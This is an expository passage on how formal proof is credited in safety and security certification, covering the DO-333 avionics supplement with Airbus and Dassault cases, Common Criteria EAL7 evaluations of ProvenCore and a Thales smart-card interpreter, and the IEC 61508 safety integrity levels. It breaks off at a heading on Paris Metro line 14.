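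Applicants must also assess the proof tool and, where necessary, qualify it by showing that it is dependable enough for its output to replace another check. DO-330, a companion document, covers this. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes how Airbus qualified three analysis tools under the older rules by running them on representative cases and checking for the expected results. Some of the confidence in a formal proof therefore comes from testing the prover.

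The last condition is that the applicant must show that compilation preserves the proved properties. Engineers usually prove properties of source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program, and a compiler bug could make a proved property false. One approach is to avoid awkward language features and choose compiler settings that keep the object code easy to trace back to the source. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) describes another approach for SPARK, a programming language that supports proof. Developers compile the contracts into the program and run its integration tests. If the compiler had corrupted a function, that function's contract would very probably fail during those tests.

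### What replaces structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how thoroughly tests have exercised the code, so it has no meaning for a proof. But it also exposes missing requirements and stray code, and a proof that the code meets its stated requirements could miss both. An applicant who replaces tests with proof must therefore meet four other objectives:

- **Coverage of each requirement.** A proof exists for each requirement, and the applicant has verified every assumption behind it.
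- **A complete set of requirements.** The requirements specify an output for all input conditions, and the input conditions for every output.
- **No unintended data flow.** The outputs depend only on the inputs that the design says they should.
- **No extraneous code.** Every piece of code traces to a requirement, and any unreachable code has come to light.

The rudder function shows why completeness matters. A function that always returned zero would keep its output between −25 and 25 and so satisfy the contract, but the pilot could not move the rudder. The contract must also require that commands within the limits pass through unchanged, and specify what happens to the others. A tool can check that the listed cases cover every input, but Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that it cannot find a requirement nobody thought of, so people still have to review the list.

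The data-flow objective would catch a spoiler function that also read the cabin temperature. For extraneous code, DO-333 calls for a review or a non-formal analysis. One reason, which Moy and Ledinot draw from the theory of computation, is that any automatic tool practical enough to use will miss some of this code.

These objectives are close to all or nothing for any one component. The sub-group concluded that it was practical to establish coverage by proof or by tests, but not yet by a mixture. If engineers prove most of a component's requirements and use tests to show that the executable code meets the rest, they must also do the conventional structural coverage analysis. The same applies if they cannot show that the requirements are complete. Joyce feared that some applicants would do almost as much testing as if they had proved nothing.

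### Credit without a failure rate

Under DO-333, a successful proof counts towards a specific objective, such as showing that the executable code complies with its low-level requirements. Passing a set of tests would earn the same credit. Neither method gives a failure rate, so the choice between them does not affect the 10^-9 calculation for the surrounding system.

Proof doesn't remove the need for testing either. Brown and colleagues expected tests to remain mandatory and to be the main way of checking the executable program. Someone has to confirm that the software works on the real computer, including its timing and its connections to other equipment. Souyris and colleagues add that Airbus develops much of the hardware for a new aircraft almost from scratch, especially for flight controls, and that its long software test campaigns also expose faults in that hardware. Cutting the tests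 to the minimum would delay finding those faults.

### Airbus's unit proofs

Airbus began moving formal tools from research into its software teams in 2001. Since 2002 it has used one of them, Caveat, for unit proof, which replaces unit testing (testing small pieces of a program one at a time). By 2013 it had used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, the A380 proofs covered significant portions of the flight control and guidance unit.

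During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as contracts. Once the C code is written, Caveat extracts its data and control flow, and an engineer compares them with the design. Caveat then tries to prove each function's contract, sometimes with human help. Airbus also analyses the compiler's output to confirm that the proved properties still hold. Because the work began under DO-178B, Airbus had to agree this process with the certification authorities as an alternative method. Its argument depended on showing that the set of proved properties was complete.

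Unit proof checks each function separately, so it can miss errors where one function relies on behavior that another does not provide. Airbus leaves the high-level requirements in ordinary language and tests the assembled program against them. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues were working on proofs for groups of functions, but they knew of no cost-effective industrial method for proving that a whole aircraft program meets its requirements.

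Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra work on the compiler's output. The savings came largely from maintenance, because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically when the code changes. Moy and Ledinot do not say how much effort Airbus saved.

Other tools at Airbus check simpler properties of much larger programs. One of them, Astrée, can prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. Its developers specialized it for a family of control programs generated from diagrams. On those it raises almost no false alarms, and it has analysed 500,000 lines of code fast enough for an industrial project. Another tool uses a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on how long a task can take to run. These analyses mostly replace work that engineers used to do by reading code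 and reasoning about it, and Airbus does not regard them as an alternative to testing.

### Dassault's robustness proofs

Dassault's experiments, which began in 2004, give a better idea of the costs. The company makes Falcon business jets with digital flight controls and generates the control software from graphical models in units of roughly 50,000 lines of code. Engineers need to know that abnormal inputs cannot push the program's internal values outside their permitted ranges. They express this as a few hundred assertions, about 90% of which are simple limits on a number.

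Control engineers had been justifying the internal assertions by hand, because designing tests to show what would happen if one broke was costly and inconclusive. The manual work took about a person-month for every release. Formal tools now prove the assertions, about 85% by abstract interpretation and the rest by deduction from contracts.

Setting up the proof also takes about a person-month, so it saves no time on a single release. After that, the analysis is largely automatic, and each further release saves about a person-month. Over ten releases, the company would spend one person-month plus some upkeep, instead of ten person-months. A major change to the algorithms would require repeating some of the set-up work.

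The comparison is with manual analysis, so it does not show how much a manufacturer would save by replacing tests. It does show that proof is worthwhile for software that the same company revises repeatedly. To set up the analysis, Dassault had to find a few extra assertions about the numerical library functions, which required deep knowledge of the flight control model and expertise in abstract interpretation. After that, the independent team that checks the models could rerun the analysis without the specialist.

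### The flight guidance studies

NASA expected applicants and certifiers to need more help than DO-333 gave them. In 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples, which it published as *DO-333 Case Studies*. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins did most of the work. All three studies use the same dual-channel flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's actual state with the desired one and generates steering commands. Each study applies a different kind of formal method and focuses on the evidence that method could supply for DO-178C's verification objectives.

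The three methods have different strengths, as Brown and colleagues explain:

- **Theorem proving** establishes a property of a formal model by mathematical argument. Constructing the proof can be difficult, or in some cases impossible, but a computer can easily check the finished proof.
- **Model checking** explores every behaviour of a model. If a property fails, the tool produces an example of how, which makes it useful for finding mistakes in a design. On a very complex model, it may be unable to reach an answer.
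- **Abstract interpretation** works from the program itself and needs little human input. It suits properties such as the absence of overflow or a limit on memory use.

The studies illustrate how to present this evidence. NASA did not intend them as a complete certification effort, and no authority had to decide whether to approve an aircraft based on them.

Moy later drew on this work to list 15 objectives that SPARK could meet. At the level of detailed requirements, contracts can show that the requirements are accurate, consistent, verifiable and written to a set standard. For source code, SPARK can show that it complies with those requirements and with parts of the architecture. With evidence about the compiler, these results extend to the executable program, and reviews help to meet the objectives that replace structural coverage. Level A software has 71 objectives, and proof cannot meet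 them all because whole groups concern planning, quality assurance and control over successive versions of the software, as the contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows.

NASA also studied tool qualification, because formal tools had rarely been qualified. Between 2014 and 2016, with encouragement from the FAA, it funded two studies under the title *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. Rockwell Collins led one with help from the University of Iowa, and Kestrel Technology carried out the other with Honeywell and another company.

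### Why few manufacturers have followed

DO-333 was written to make proof routine, but according to Moy, no certification project had publicly acknowledged using it five years after it appeared. Formal methods in general were used more than this suggests. Airbus had started using them under the older rules, and Lockheed Martin used SPARK in 1997 for control software on the C-130J military transport.

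Moy's main explanation was that the industry had not agreed on how to apply DO-333, despite the committee's efforts to publicise it. The FAA's guide to the new standard, written for engineers who knew DO-178B, covered only the core document, not the supplements. Moy had discussed a detailed process for SPARK with the American and European authorities and reported that they were favourable by 2017. As SPARK product manager at AdaCore, which sells it, Moy had an interest in reporting this.

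Cost probably matters as much as the certifiers' attitude. A company new to proof has to train or hire people, write contracts for its code, qualify tools and justify its assumptions before it saves anything. It must keep its test equipment, since tests on the real hardware remain compulsory. If it proves only part of a component, it may also have to keep most of the unit tests. Airbus and Dassault could spread the initial cost over many releases, but a supplier with a single product and a deadline might never recover it.

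The evidence for savings is also limited. It comes from two manufacturers that chose proof and from companies that sell the tools. Several of the people reporting it helped write DO-333. Their accounts are specific enough to believe, but nobody has published a comparison in which similar teams developed the same aircraft software with and without proof.

### A verified compiler in 2026

In 2017 Moy saw no reasonable way to demonstrate that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in all possible cases. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. In the most recent advance, it was qualified early in 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional turboprops. The project describes this as the first time anyone could claim certification credit for critical aircraft software, under DO-178C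 and DO-333, from using a compiler.

AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that proofs about the source code can now replace certain tests of the object code, including tests of whether it meets its low-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs. This credit applies even when the compiler optimizes the program, which normally makes the object code harder to trace. AbsInt sells CompCert, and its announcement does not give the number of tests the ATR project avoided.

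The proof did not cover CompCert's front end, the part that first processes the C code, and a 2023 release fixed minor problems there. Qualification was also slow, given that CompCert was first publicly released in 2008 and Airbus was considering compilers of this kind by 2009. AbsInt did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus, and the project calls it "a huge effort".

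## Common Criteria: formal proof against attackers

The Common Criteria are an international standard from 1999 for evaluating the security of computer products. Unlike the airliner rules, which leave sabotage out of the calculation, they assume that someone will try to make the product fail. Their two highest assurance levels require formal proof, but no level sets a maximum probability of failure.

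### How an evaluation works

The developer first writes a security target. This document identifies the product, or the part of it to be evaluated, and lists the threats it should withstand, the security functions that counter them, and any assumptions about its surroundings. An independent laboratory checks the product against the security target. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

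In France, that authority is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. In a report on smart-card software, ANSSI (2026) names Thales as the software's developer and the evaluation's sponsor, and CEA-Leti, a research institute in Grenoble, as the laboratory.

A certificate means only that the product has the security features described in its security target, so a developer can narrow what the certificate covers by writing a narrower target. Buyers can guard against this by insisting that the product meet a protection profile, which is a standard set of requirements for one type of product. The Thales software did not follow a protection profile.

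Each certificate gives one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. As Beckert, Bruns and Grebing explain in *Mind the Gap*, the levels measure how thoroughly evaluators have checked the developer's claims, although people often mistake the levels for a measure of security. A firewall that claims to block one kind of traffic could have a higher level than one that claims to block twenty.

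The table below uses the level names from ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). The document requirements follow a summary by seL4, an open-source project that maintains a formally proved operating-system kernel. "Semi-formal" means written in a notation with fixed rules but no exact mathematical meaning, such as a standard type of software diagram.

| Level | Name | Functional specification | Design | Source code |
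|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic | Not required | Not required |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Security-enforcing parts | Basic | Not required |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Complete summary | Architectural | Not required |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete | Modular | Supplied |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified, designed and tested | Complete, semi-formal | Modular, semi-formal | Supplied |
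| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Complete, semi-formal | Complete, semi-formal | Fully mapped to the design |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Complete, formal | Complete, formal | Fully mapped to the design |

### What EAL6 and EAL7 require

From EAL6 upwards, the developer also needs a security policy model, which defines mathematically what "secure" means for the product. The functional specification describes what each security function does, and the design describes how the product's parts work together to carry out those functions.

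For example, suppose the policy for an electronic purse, a smart card that holds money, is that every payment leaves a record. The functional specification requires the card to refuse a payment and report an error when its log is full. The design names the module that checks the log for space before each payment. One proof shows that any card meeting the functional specification satisfies the policy, and another shows that any card built to the design meets the functional specification.

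The rigour of each proof depends on the documents it connects. At EAL6 only the policy model must be formal. At EAL7 the functional specification and the high-level design must be formal too, and the developer must prove mathematically that they correspond, though a semi-formal description is still enough for individual modules.

The developer must map the whole design to the code but may do so informally. Suppose a programmer makes an off-by-one error in the check for a full log, so that the card accepts one payment too many and overwrites an old record. Both proofs would still be valid, because they concern the design, in which the check is right. Critics call this "testing the paperwork". Beckert and colleagues also cite work by DeLong and Rushby, who found that the gap between the documents and the actual product widens at the higher levels.

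Testing has to find such mistakes, and EAL7 requires a lot of it. *Tooling in Support of Common Criteria Evaluation* (Toll, Weber et al., 2007) describes an IBM project that began in 1998 to build a smart-card operating system for EAL7. The tests had to exercise all of the code, but on IBM's chip the compiler inserted padding instructions that could never run, and the developers would have to explain those cases to the evaluators. The documentation ran to several thousand pages.

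The IBM team divided the project into six nearly equal parts, only one of which was formal modelling. The others were design, implementation, testing, documentation, and the search for vulnerabilities and hidden communication channels. DO-333 lets a proof replace some tests of aircraft software. The Common Criteria have no such explicit rule, although Beckert and colleagues think a formal proof of the code could replace functional testing altogether.

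### seL4: a proof without a certificate

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers used a theorem prover to show that the source code implements the specification, and then extended the proof to the binary program that the processor runs. This covers both the informal step that EAL7 allows and any errors introduced by the compiler.

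In 2010, Beckert and colleagues listed seL4 among projects that had been verified but not yet certified. The seL4 project's account of how its proofs relate to the Common Criteria still mentions no certificate. It presents the proofs as evidence that companies can use when seeking certification for products built on seL4.

The seL4 proofs give such a company much of the evidence for development, but development is only one of the standard's six classes of assurance. The company must supply the rest of the evidence for its own product, including for testing, vulnerability assessment and support over the product's life.

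### ProvenCore at EAL7

ProvenCore is a microkernel from the French company Prove & Run, now ProvenRun. It runs a device's most sensitive programs in a protected area of the processor, separate from the ordinary operating system. ANSSI (2019) certified version 1.0 at EAL7 on 29 May 2019, after the laboratory Trusted Labs evaluated it. ProvenRun announced the certificate for its Arm Cortex-A version and said that no other operating system had reached EAL7.

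#### What the company proved

*Formal Proof of a Secure OS Full Trusted Computing Base* (Bolignano, 2019), by the company's founder, describes a chain of models running from the security policy through the functional specification and design to the source code. Each model refines the one above, meaning it allows only behaviour that the more abstract model also allows. So if no program can read another's memory in the abstract model, the same is true of the code. EAL7 required formal methods only as far as the design, but the company extended them to the source code.

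The kernel enforces a fixed table of which programs may communicate and which devices they may use. In an internet gateway, for example, one program could handle traffic from outside, another could handle the internal network, and a filter could sit between them. An attacker who took over the first program would still have to go through the filter. The kernel's proof shows that the filter can't be bypassed, but not that it blocks the right messages.

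The design also keeps the privileged part of the system small. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary services, according to ProvenRun's *Securing the “Secure World”*.

#### What the proof assumed

Bolignano acknowledges that the proof does not cover its own hypotheses, resistance to physical attacks, unsuitable architectures, the people involved, or whether the chosen security properties are the right ones.

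The largest assumption was that the processor would keep areas of memory apart as its documentation describes. In 2019, the company was still planning to extend the evaluation to the hardware. An attacker with physical access to the device might disturb its power supply so that the processor skips the instruction that checks the table. The device would then no longer behave like the model, even though the proof contained no mistake.

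For this reason, EAL7 also requires penetration testing, in which the laboratory tries to break into the product while imitating the most capable class of attacker in the standard. EAL6 has the same requirement, so EAL7 adds formal evidence but does not test the product against a stronger attacker.

ProvenRun claimed that formal proof left "almost no attack surface to hackers". But even in its 2026 report on the Thales software, also certified at EAL7, ANSSI warns that its certification does not guarantee that a product is free of exploitable vulnerabilities.

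### A smart-card interpreter at EAL7

The Thales software is part of a Java Card platform, which lets one card run several small programs, or applets, such as one for a bank and one for public transport. An interpreter executes the applets' instructions and keeps their data apart. ANSSI certified the interpreter at EAL7 in February 2026. It also certified an interpreter for an earlier version of the platform (ANSSI, 2026).

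The EAL7 certificate covers only the interpreter. The whole platform already had a certificate at EAL6, with one added requirement. According to data that sec-certs' *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine* extracted from the security target, the formal policy model does not cover installing or deleting applets. The security target also assumes that someone has verified each applet before it reaches the card. ANSSI makes this verification a condition of use and requires verifiers to follow Thales's guide. If they let through an applet that treats a number as a memory address, the proof may no longer apply.

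CEA-List, another French research institute, helped Thales with the proofs. Its paper *Towards the formal certification of security products* reports that its tools automatically applied high-level security properties to each line of code, producing tens of thousands of small proofs. With these tools, Thales moved from EAL6 in 2022 to EAL7. Like Prove & Run, Thales applied formal proof to the code itself, although the standard would have accepted an informal argument there.

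### Why there is no failure rate

Butler and Finelli could speak of a program's failure rate because its inputs arrive more or less at random. An attacker chooses the inputs.

Suppose a card accepts a 64-bit number and reveals its secret key for exactly one value. Someone sending a million random numbers per second would take about 585,000 years on average to hit that value. The card is extremely reliable by the standards of aircraft testing, but an attacker who reads the code and works out the value needs only one attempt.

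For the same reason, millions of hours without a failure provide almost no evidence that a system will withstand someone who starts looking for a weakness tomorrow, though they are good evidence about ordinary use.

Failures also don't arrive at a steady rate. A million identical cards may run for years without a successful attack, but once someone publishes a method, thousands could fail in a week. The average failure rate from the earlier years would not have predicted this. AI models have the same problem, because people who try to misuse them also search for inputs that get past the safeguards.

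Formal proof is better suited to this problem because, within its model, it leaves no failing input for an attacker to find. Attackers can still look for weaknesses in the proof's assumptions and in the parts of a product that nobody modelled.

### Scoring the effort of an attack

Evaluators estimate how hard an attack would be instead of estimating a probability. Following the standard's evaluation manual, they assign points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, and the inside knowledge, access to the product and equipment required. The total is called the attack potential. At the highest grade of vulnerability analysis, the product must withstand every attack that scores below 25.

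An attack scores 21 if it takes two months (7 points) and needs an expert (6), restricted design information (3), easy access to the product (1) and specialized equipment (4). A product vulnerable to this attack fails. If the same attack took four months, the time would earn 13 points and the total would be 27, so the product could pass even though the evaluators know how to break it.

ANSSI notes that the scale for smart cards is stricter than this general one. Bolignano expresses ProvenCore's goal more directly, as resistance to remote attacks with budgets typically over €10 million. Points and budgets both measure the resources an attack would take, but not how many people will try, which depends on what they could gain. A card that stores bus fares could therefore receive the same score as one that protects a government's communications.

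The scores also depend heavily on judgement. Two experienced evaluators could disagree about whether an attack takes two months or four, which in this example would change the result. At the highest levels, the laboratories do not have a complete shared method. Where the manual did not cover a requirement, CEA-Leti used its own methods with ANSSI's approval.

Scores can also fall after certification. If someone published the attack above with a ready-made tool, a reasonably skilled person might repeat it in a day with ordinary equipment and no inside information. The score would drop from 27 to 4. The Thales certificate is valid for five years, long enough for attackers to develop such tools.

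### Few products and limited recognition

When Beckert and colleagues checked the official list in March 2010, it had over a thousand certified products. Three hardware devices had reached EAL6 or higher, and no software products had. Their count seems to leave out an operating system for aircraft computers that the American scheme certified at EAL6 with additions in 2008. Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2008) describes that system. Even with it included, very few products had reached the top levels. Since then, the French scheme has certified ProvenCore and the Thales interpreters at EAL7, and sec-certs lists a Dutch security target that claims EAL7 with additions.

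International rules give developers little reason to seek such high levels. Under the worldwide recognition agreement of 2014, countries accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, plus requirements for fixing flaws after release. Outside Europe, the Thales interpreter's certificate therefore counts as EAL2. Under a European agreement from 2010, countries accept certificates up to EAL7, but only for smart cards and similar devices.

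The United States has stopped using the levels and now evaluates commercial products against protection profiles, which set out specific tests for each type of product. Laboratories can repeat those tests and compare the results more easily than they can compare two developers' formal models. However, a developer with a much stronger proof cannot earn a higher grade under the American scheme.

The European Union is replacing its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which is still based on the Common Criteria. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on the strength of the attackers considered in the vulnerability analysis. A product can therefore reach "high" without any formal proof.

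The old and new schemes overlapped in 2026. The Thales interpreter received its certificate under French rules in February, and ANSSI's *Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-60* (2026) covers another Java Card platform approved under the EUCC in June. ANSSI's catalogue lists valid certificates from both schemes. The new scheme offers no stronger guarantee than the old one, and another EUCC report by ANSSI (2026) repeats the warning about exploitable vulnerabilities.

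The L4Re separation kernel, which keeps programs in separate security domains, does much the same job as ProvenCore. According to sec-certs, it received one of the new EUCC certificates in April 2026, at EAL4 with additions, which requires no formal model.

### Whether the top levels are worth the cost

Bolignano argues that buyers need certification because they cannot check everything themselves or rely on the developer's word, and because they need a way to compare products. The evaluation also covers installation and maintenance, where a perfectly proved kernel could still go wrong. Toll and colleagues go further, arguing that only systems evaluated at EAL6, EAL7 or the equivalent levels of older standards have been shown to be generally resistant to sophisticated attacks. Bolignano and Toll's group had both built systems for EAL7, which may help explain their support for certification.

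Critics complain about the cost and the paperwork. Beckert and colleagues want certifiers to make more use of proofs about code, but they oppose adding a level above EAL7 because they fear it would make industry even less willing to adopt formal verification.

ProvenRun's later choices support that concern. The company still advertises formal proof, but it is no longer seeking EAL7, the level that requires it. In 2022, it completed an evaluation of ProvenCore on another type of processor at EAL5 with additions, and did not ask ANSSI for a certificate. It is now seeking EAL5 with additions for a device that protects cryptographic keys. Those additions include the same grade of vulnerability analysis as EAL7, so the laboratory will imitate equally capable attackers.

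## IEC 61508: failure rates for hardware, methods for software

Unlike Common Criteria levels, the grades of IEC 61508 have failure rates attached. The standard covers electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as the sensor, computer and valve that cut off the supply to a chemical tank when its pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998 and issued a second edition in 2010. Railways, process plants, machinery and cars have their own versions.

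IEC writes the standard but does not certify products. Independent companies, such as exida and the German TÜV firms, usually issue the certificates.

### From tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

Before IEC 61508, safety engineers tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, as Ladkin explains in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011). Under the standard, they estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

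Lundteigen (2026) describes the procedure in *Functional Safety*. Engineers first estimate how often each hazardous event would happen if the equipment had no safety systems. They compare that estimate with the frequency that the authorities, the company or society will accept. If the estimate is higher, they add safety functions and other protection to reduce the frequency to the accepted level.

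Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year, and the owner will accept one rupture in 2,000 years. A relief valve fails to open one time in ten, so on its own it would allow a rupture every ten years. An automatic shutdown function, if it fails independently of the valve, must reduce this by a further factor of 200. It may therefore fail only once in 200 demands:

1 per year × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years.

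Each safety function receives one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how reliable it has to be. The shutdown function, with a permitted failure probability of 0.005, is in the range for SIL 2.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
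| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The middle column applies to functions that have to act less than once a year on average. The right-hand column applies to functions that act more often or run continuously, as many railway signalling functions do.

The strictest hourly figure, 10^-9, equals the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, though a SIL 4 function may fail up to ten times as often. If a design needs a function to be more reliable than SIL 4, engineers treat the target as unrealistic and change the design. Some industries rule out SIL 4, but railways use it for many signalling functions because few other systems can help reduce the risk.

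### How hardware gets a calculated rate

A shutdown valve may not move for years, so nobody notices that it has failed until someone tests it. Suppose it fails at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test it every τ hours. The chance that it has already failed rises from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one. On average, the probability of failure on demand is therefore about

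λτ/2.

A valve that fails once in a million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) has an average failure probability of 0.0044, which is within the range for SIL 2. Testing the same valve monthly would reduce this to about 0.0004, which is within the range for SIL 3.

Besides meeting the calculated probability target, the design must tolerate a minimum number of hardware faults, which depends on the SIL and the complexity of the devices. After installation, the plant's owner records failures and recalculates the probability. If the valve fails more often than expected, the owner can replace it or test it more frequently.

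### How the tables treat formal methods

Software has no such failure rate to put into the formula. Part 3 of the standard instead contains tables of techniques for each stage of software development. For each SIL, a technique is "highly recommended", "recommended", "not recommended" or unrated.

In the 2010 tables, formal methods are unrated at SIL 1, recommended at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommended at SIL 4, according to Escher Technologies' *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*. The ratings are the same for formal specification of the safety requirements, formal design, formal proof during verification, and formal modelling during validation. By comparison, testing and automated analysis of the code are highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards.

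Even at SIL 4, "highly recommended" methods are not compulsory. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015), allows developers to use alternatives that meet the spirit of the standard, provided the assessor agrees that they are appropriate for the SIL. The assessor should come from a separate organization for SIL 4, but an independent person is enough for SIL 1.

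An advisory annex also defines three grades of rigor for the evidence. The lowest has few or no objective acceptance criteria, as with a field trial. The middle grade has objective criteria, such as how much of the code the tests exercised. The highest requires systematic reasoning that the software has the desired property, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests the lowest grade for SIL 1 and SIL 2, the middle grade for SIL 3 where available, and the highest available grade for SIL 4.

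### Ladkin's two objections

Ladkin objects that the standard assigns software a SIL, which is defined by a rate of dangerous failures, but never requires anyone to demonstrate that rate. Part 3 only recommends methods, and there is no reliable evidence that using them achieves the rate. Part 3 also does not require developers to demonstrate any other property of the finished software, an omission Ladkin calls disastrous.

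Some companies have evidence about their own error rates. Estimates for safety-critical code are typically one to three errors per thousand lines, and the British company Praxis demonstrated rates up to a hundred times lower. But these results depend on the company's culture and experienced staff as well as its methods, so another company could use the same methods and make many more errors.

Ladkin also objects that the term "formal methods" is too vague for anyone to know whether they have complied. It covers hundreds of techniques, for everything from writing requirements to checking machine code. A company that asks a summer intern to prove that a design meets its requirements has used a formal method, even though the intern may have misunderstood the requirements and the programmers may have departed from the design.

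*The Use of Formal Methods*, a later chapter, discusses a design drawn in UML, a common notation for software diagrams. Most experts would not count this as a formal method, because two engineers can interpret the same diagram differently. It is less clear whether it counts if a commercial tool generates code directly from the diagram.

Ladkin proposed replacing the single entry with a list of 26 specific tasks, such as proving that the design meets the safety requirements. Developers would have to state which techniques and tools they used and which properties of the software they had established.

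### The case for grading effort

Lundteigen explains that engineers use SILs as well as failure rates because a failure rate gives no guidance on how to structure a program, choose tools or organize their work. It also leaves out some types of failure and depends on uncertain data and models. The SIL therefore also indicates how much effort and rigour a function requires, with stricter demands at SIL 3 than at SIL 1.

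This is a good reason to grade the work, but it does not answer Ladkin's first objection, because it does not show that SIL 3 methods produce software that fails a tenth as often as SIL 2 software. Certifiers of aircraft software also lack this kind of evidence, but the FAA keeps the Level A process separate from the 10^-9 calculation, whereas IEC 61508 uses one label for both the effort and the failure rate.

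### Evidence from past use

The standard does offer one statistical route for software, which an annex to Part 7 describes under the heading "proven in use": drawing conclusions from a record of past use. Nearly 500,000 hours without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. For a continuous function, that is only the loosest limit for SIL 1.

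The annex also requires that everyone used exactly the same version, in the same environment and with the same mix of inputs as in the planned use, and that no failure could have gone unnoticed. Ladkin argues that relaxing these conditions even slightly is unsafe, because a small change in a program's inputs can completely change its behaviour. The annex is therefore almost useless for most software.

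Testing whether software meets a failure target is more feasible for functions that rarely have to act. By the formula for failure-free tests, 3,000 realistic demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 10^-3, the upper limit for SIL 3.

Ladkin suggested changing the scale so that tests could support a claim to meet each level. The three ordinary software levels would be 10^-3, 10^-4 and 10^-5 failures per hour, which would require failure-free tests of 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 hours for 95% confidence. For anything stricter, the developer would have to pass the longest test and present evidence from proofs about the software.

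### Getting a number from a proof

Ladkin also describes Littlewood and Rushby's method for combining a proof with a failure rate in systems with two channels. Channel A does the normal work and is too complex for anyone to believe it is perfect. Channel B is very simple and only has to bring the system to a safe state if A fails.

If B has no faults, the system is safe even when A fails, so it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The method cautiously assumes that an imperfect B always fails when A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. This avoids the problem with multiplying two failure rates, which is that both programs may fail on the same difficult inputs.

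Suppose tests support a failure probability of 10^-3 for A, and proofs and other checks make the assessor 99.9% confident that B is perfect. Their product is 10^-6. The assessor must then allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. Ladkin uses 10^-5 for this, following a limit on such claims in the British nuclear industry. The total is

10^-5 + 10^-6 = 1.1 × 10^-5,

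which is just within the range for SIL 4 on demand. Shared causes account for about nine-tenths of it, so more testing of A or a stronger proof of B would hardly change the result. The 99.9% is also the assessor's judgement, which has to allow for errors in the proof tool and gaps in the specification.

### Assurance points in IEC TS 61508-3-2

*Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) pointed out that the 2010 edition also did not require developers to check that requirements were consistent or complete, even though most errors in critical systems arise in the requirements. It called for new clauses in the standard and a technical specification explaining how to use formal methods for these checks.

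In August 2024, IEC published a technical specification on formal methods, IEC TS 61508-3-2, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. It replaces the vague term "formal methods" with "mathematical and logical techniques" and lists particular techniques and the properties each can establish.

Its central idea is the assurance point, which consists of two pieces of software or documentation and a property of the pair that someone could prove mathematically. For example, the two pieces could be the design of a train's door controller and a requirement that the doors stay locked while the train is moving. The property would be that every behaviour the design allows satisfies the requirement.

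The clauses follow the software through development:

- **Safety requirements.** Developers write them in a formal language.
- **Design.** They also specify the architecture and design formally, so that they can compare the design with the requirements.
- **Source code.** They choose the version of the program that counts as the source, since some tools translate a program through several languages.
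- **Object code.** A further clause covers compilation into the code that the processor runs.
- **Run-time errors.** The last step deals with errors such as division by zero. IEC warns that the techniques in the 2010 tables do not rule these out, although good modern methods can rule out many of them.

This is very close to the chain Ladkin proposed in 2010. Ladkin wanted a rigorous demonstration at every step, starting with a check that the requirements are consistent and "relatively complete", meaning they rule out every danger that the requirements' language can describe. If that language has terms for doors, speed and platforms, the requirements must cover every dangerous combination of them. They would still miss a danger from smoke if the language had no term for smoke.

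IEC acknowledges that even if a proof is possible, it may be too complex to write out in full or for an assessor to check reliably. IEC claims only that using some or all of the assurance points "enhances the confidence" that the software meets its SIL requirements. This does not give the developer a failure rate to add to the hardware calculation.

### The third edition

A new edition of the whole standard is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The vote on the software part closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), the new edition clarifies the requirements on formal methods in every phase of software development and refers to the 2024 specification. IEC has also revised the annex on past use, adding explanations and examples.

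The new edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved. Systematic capability is a grade of confidence that design errors will not prevent the component from meeting a given SIL. This partly answers the charge of incoherence, because it makes clearer that software receives a grade of confidence and not a measured failure rate. But the draft that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote still contained the tables of techniques.

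### Paris Metro line 14

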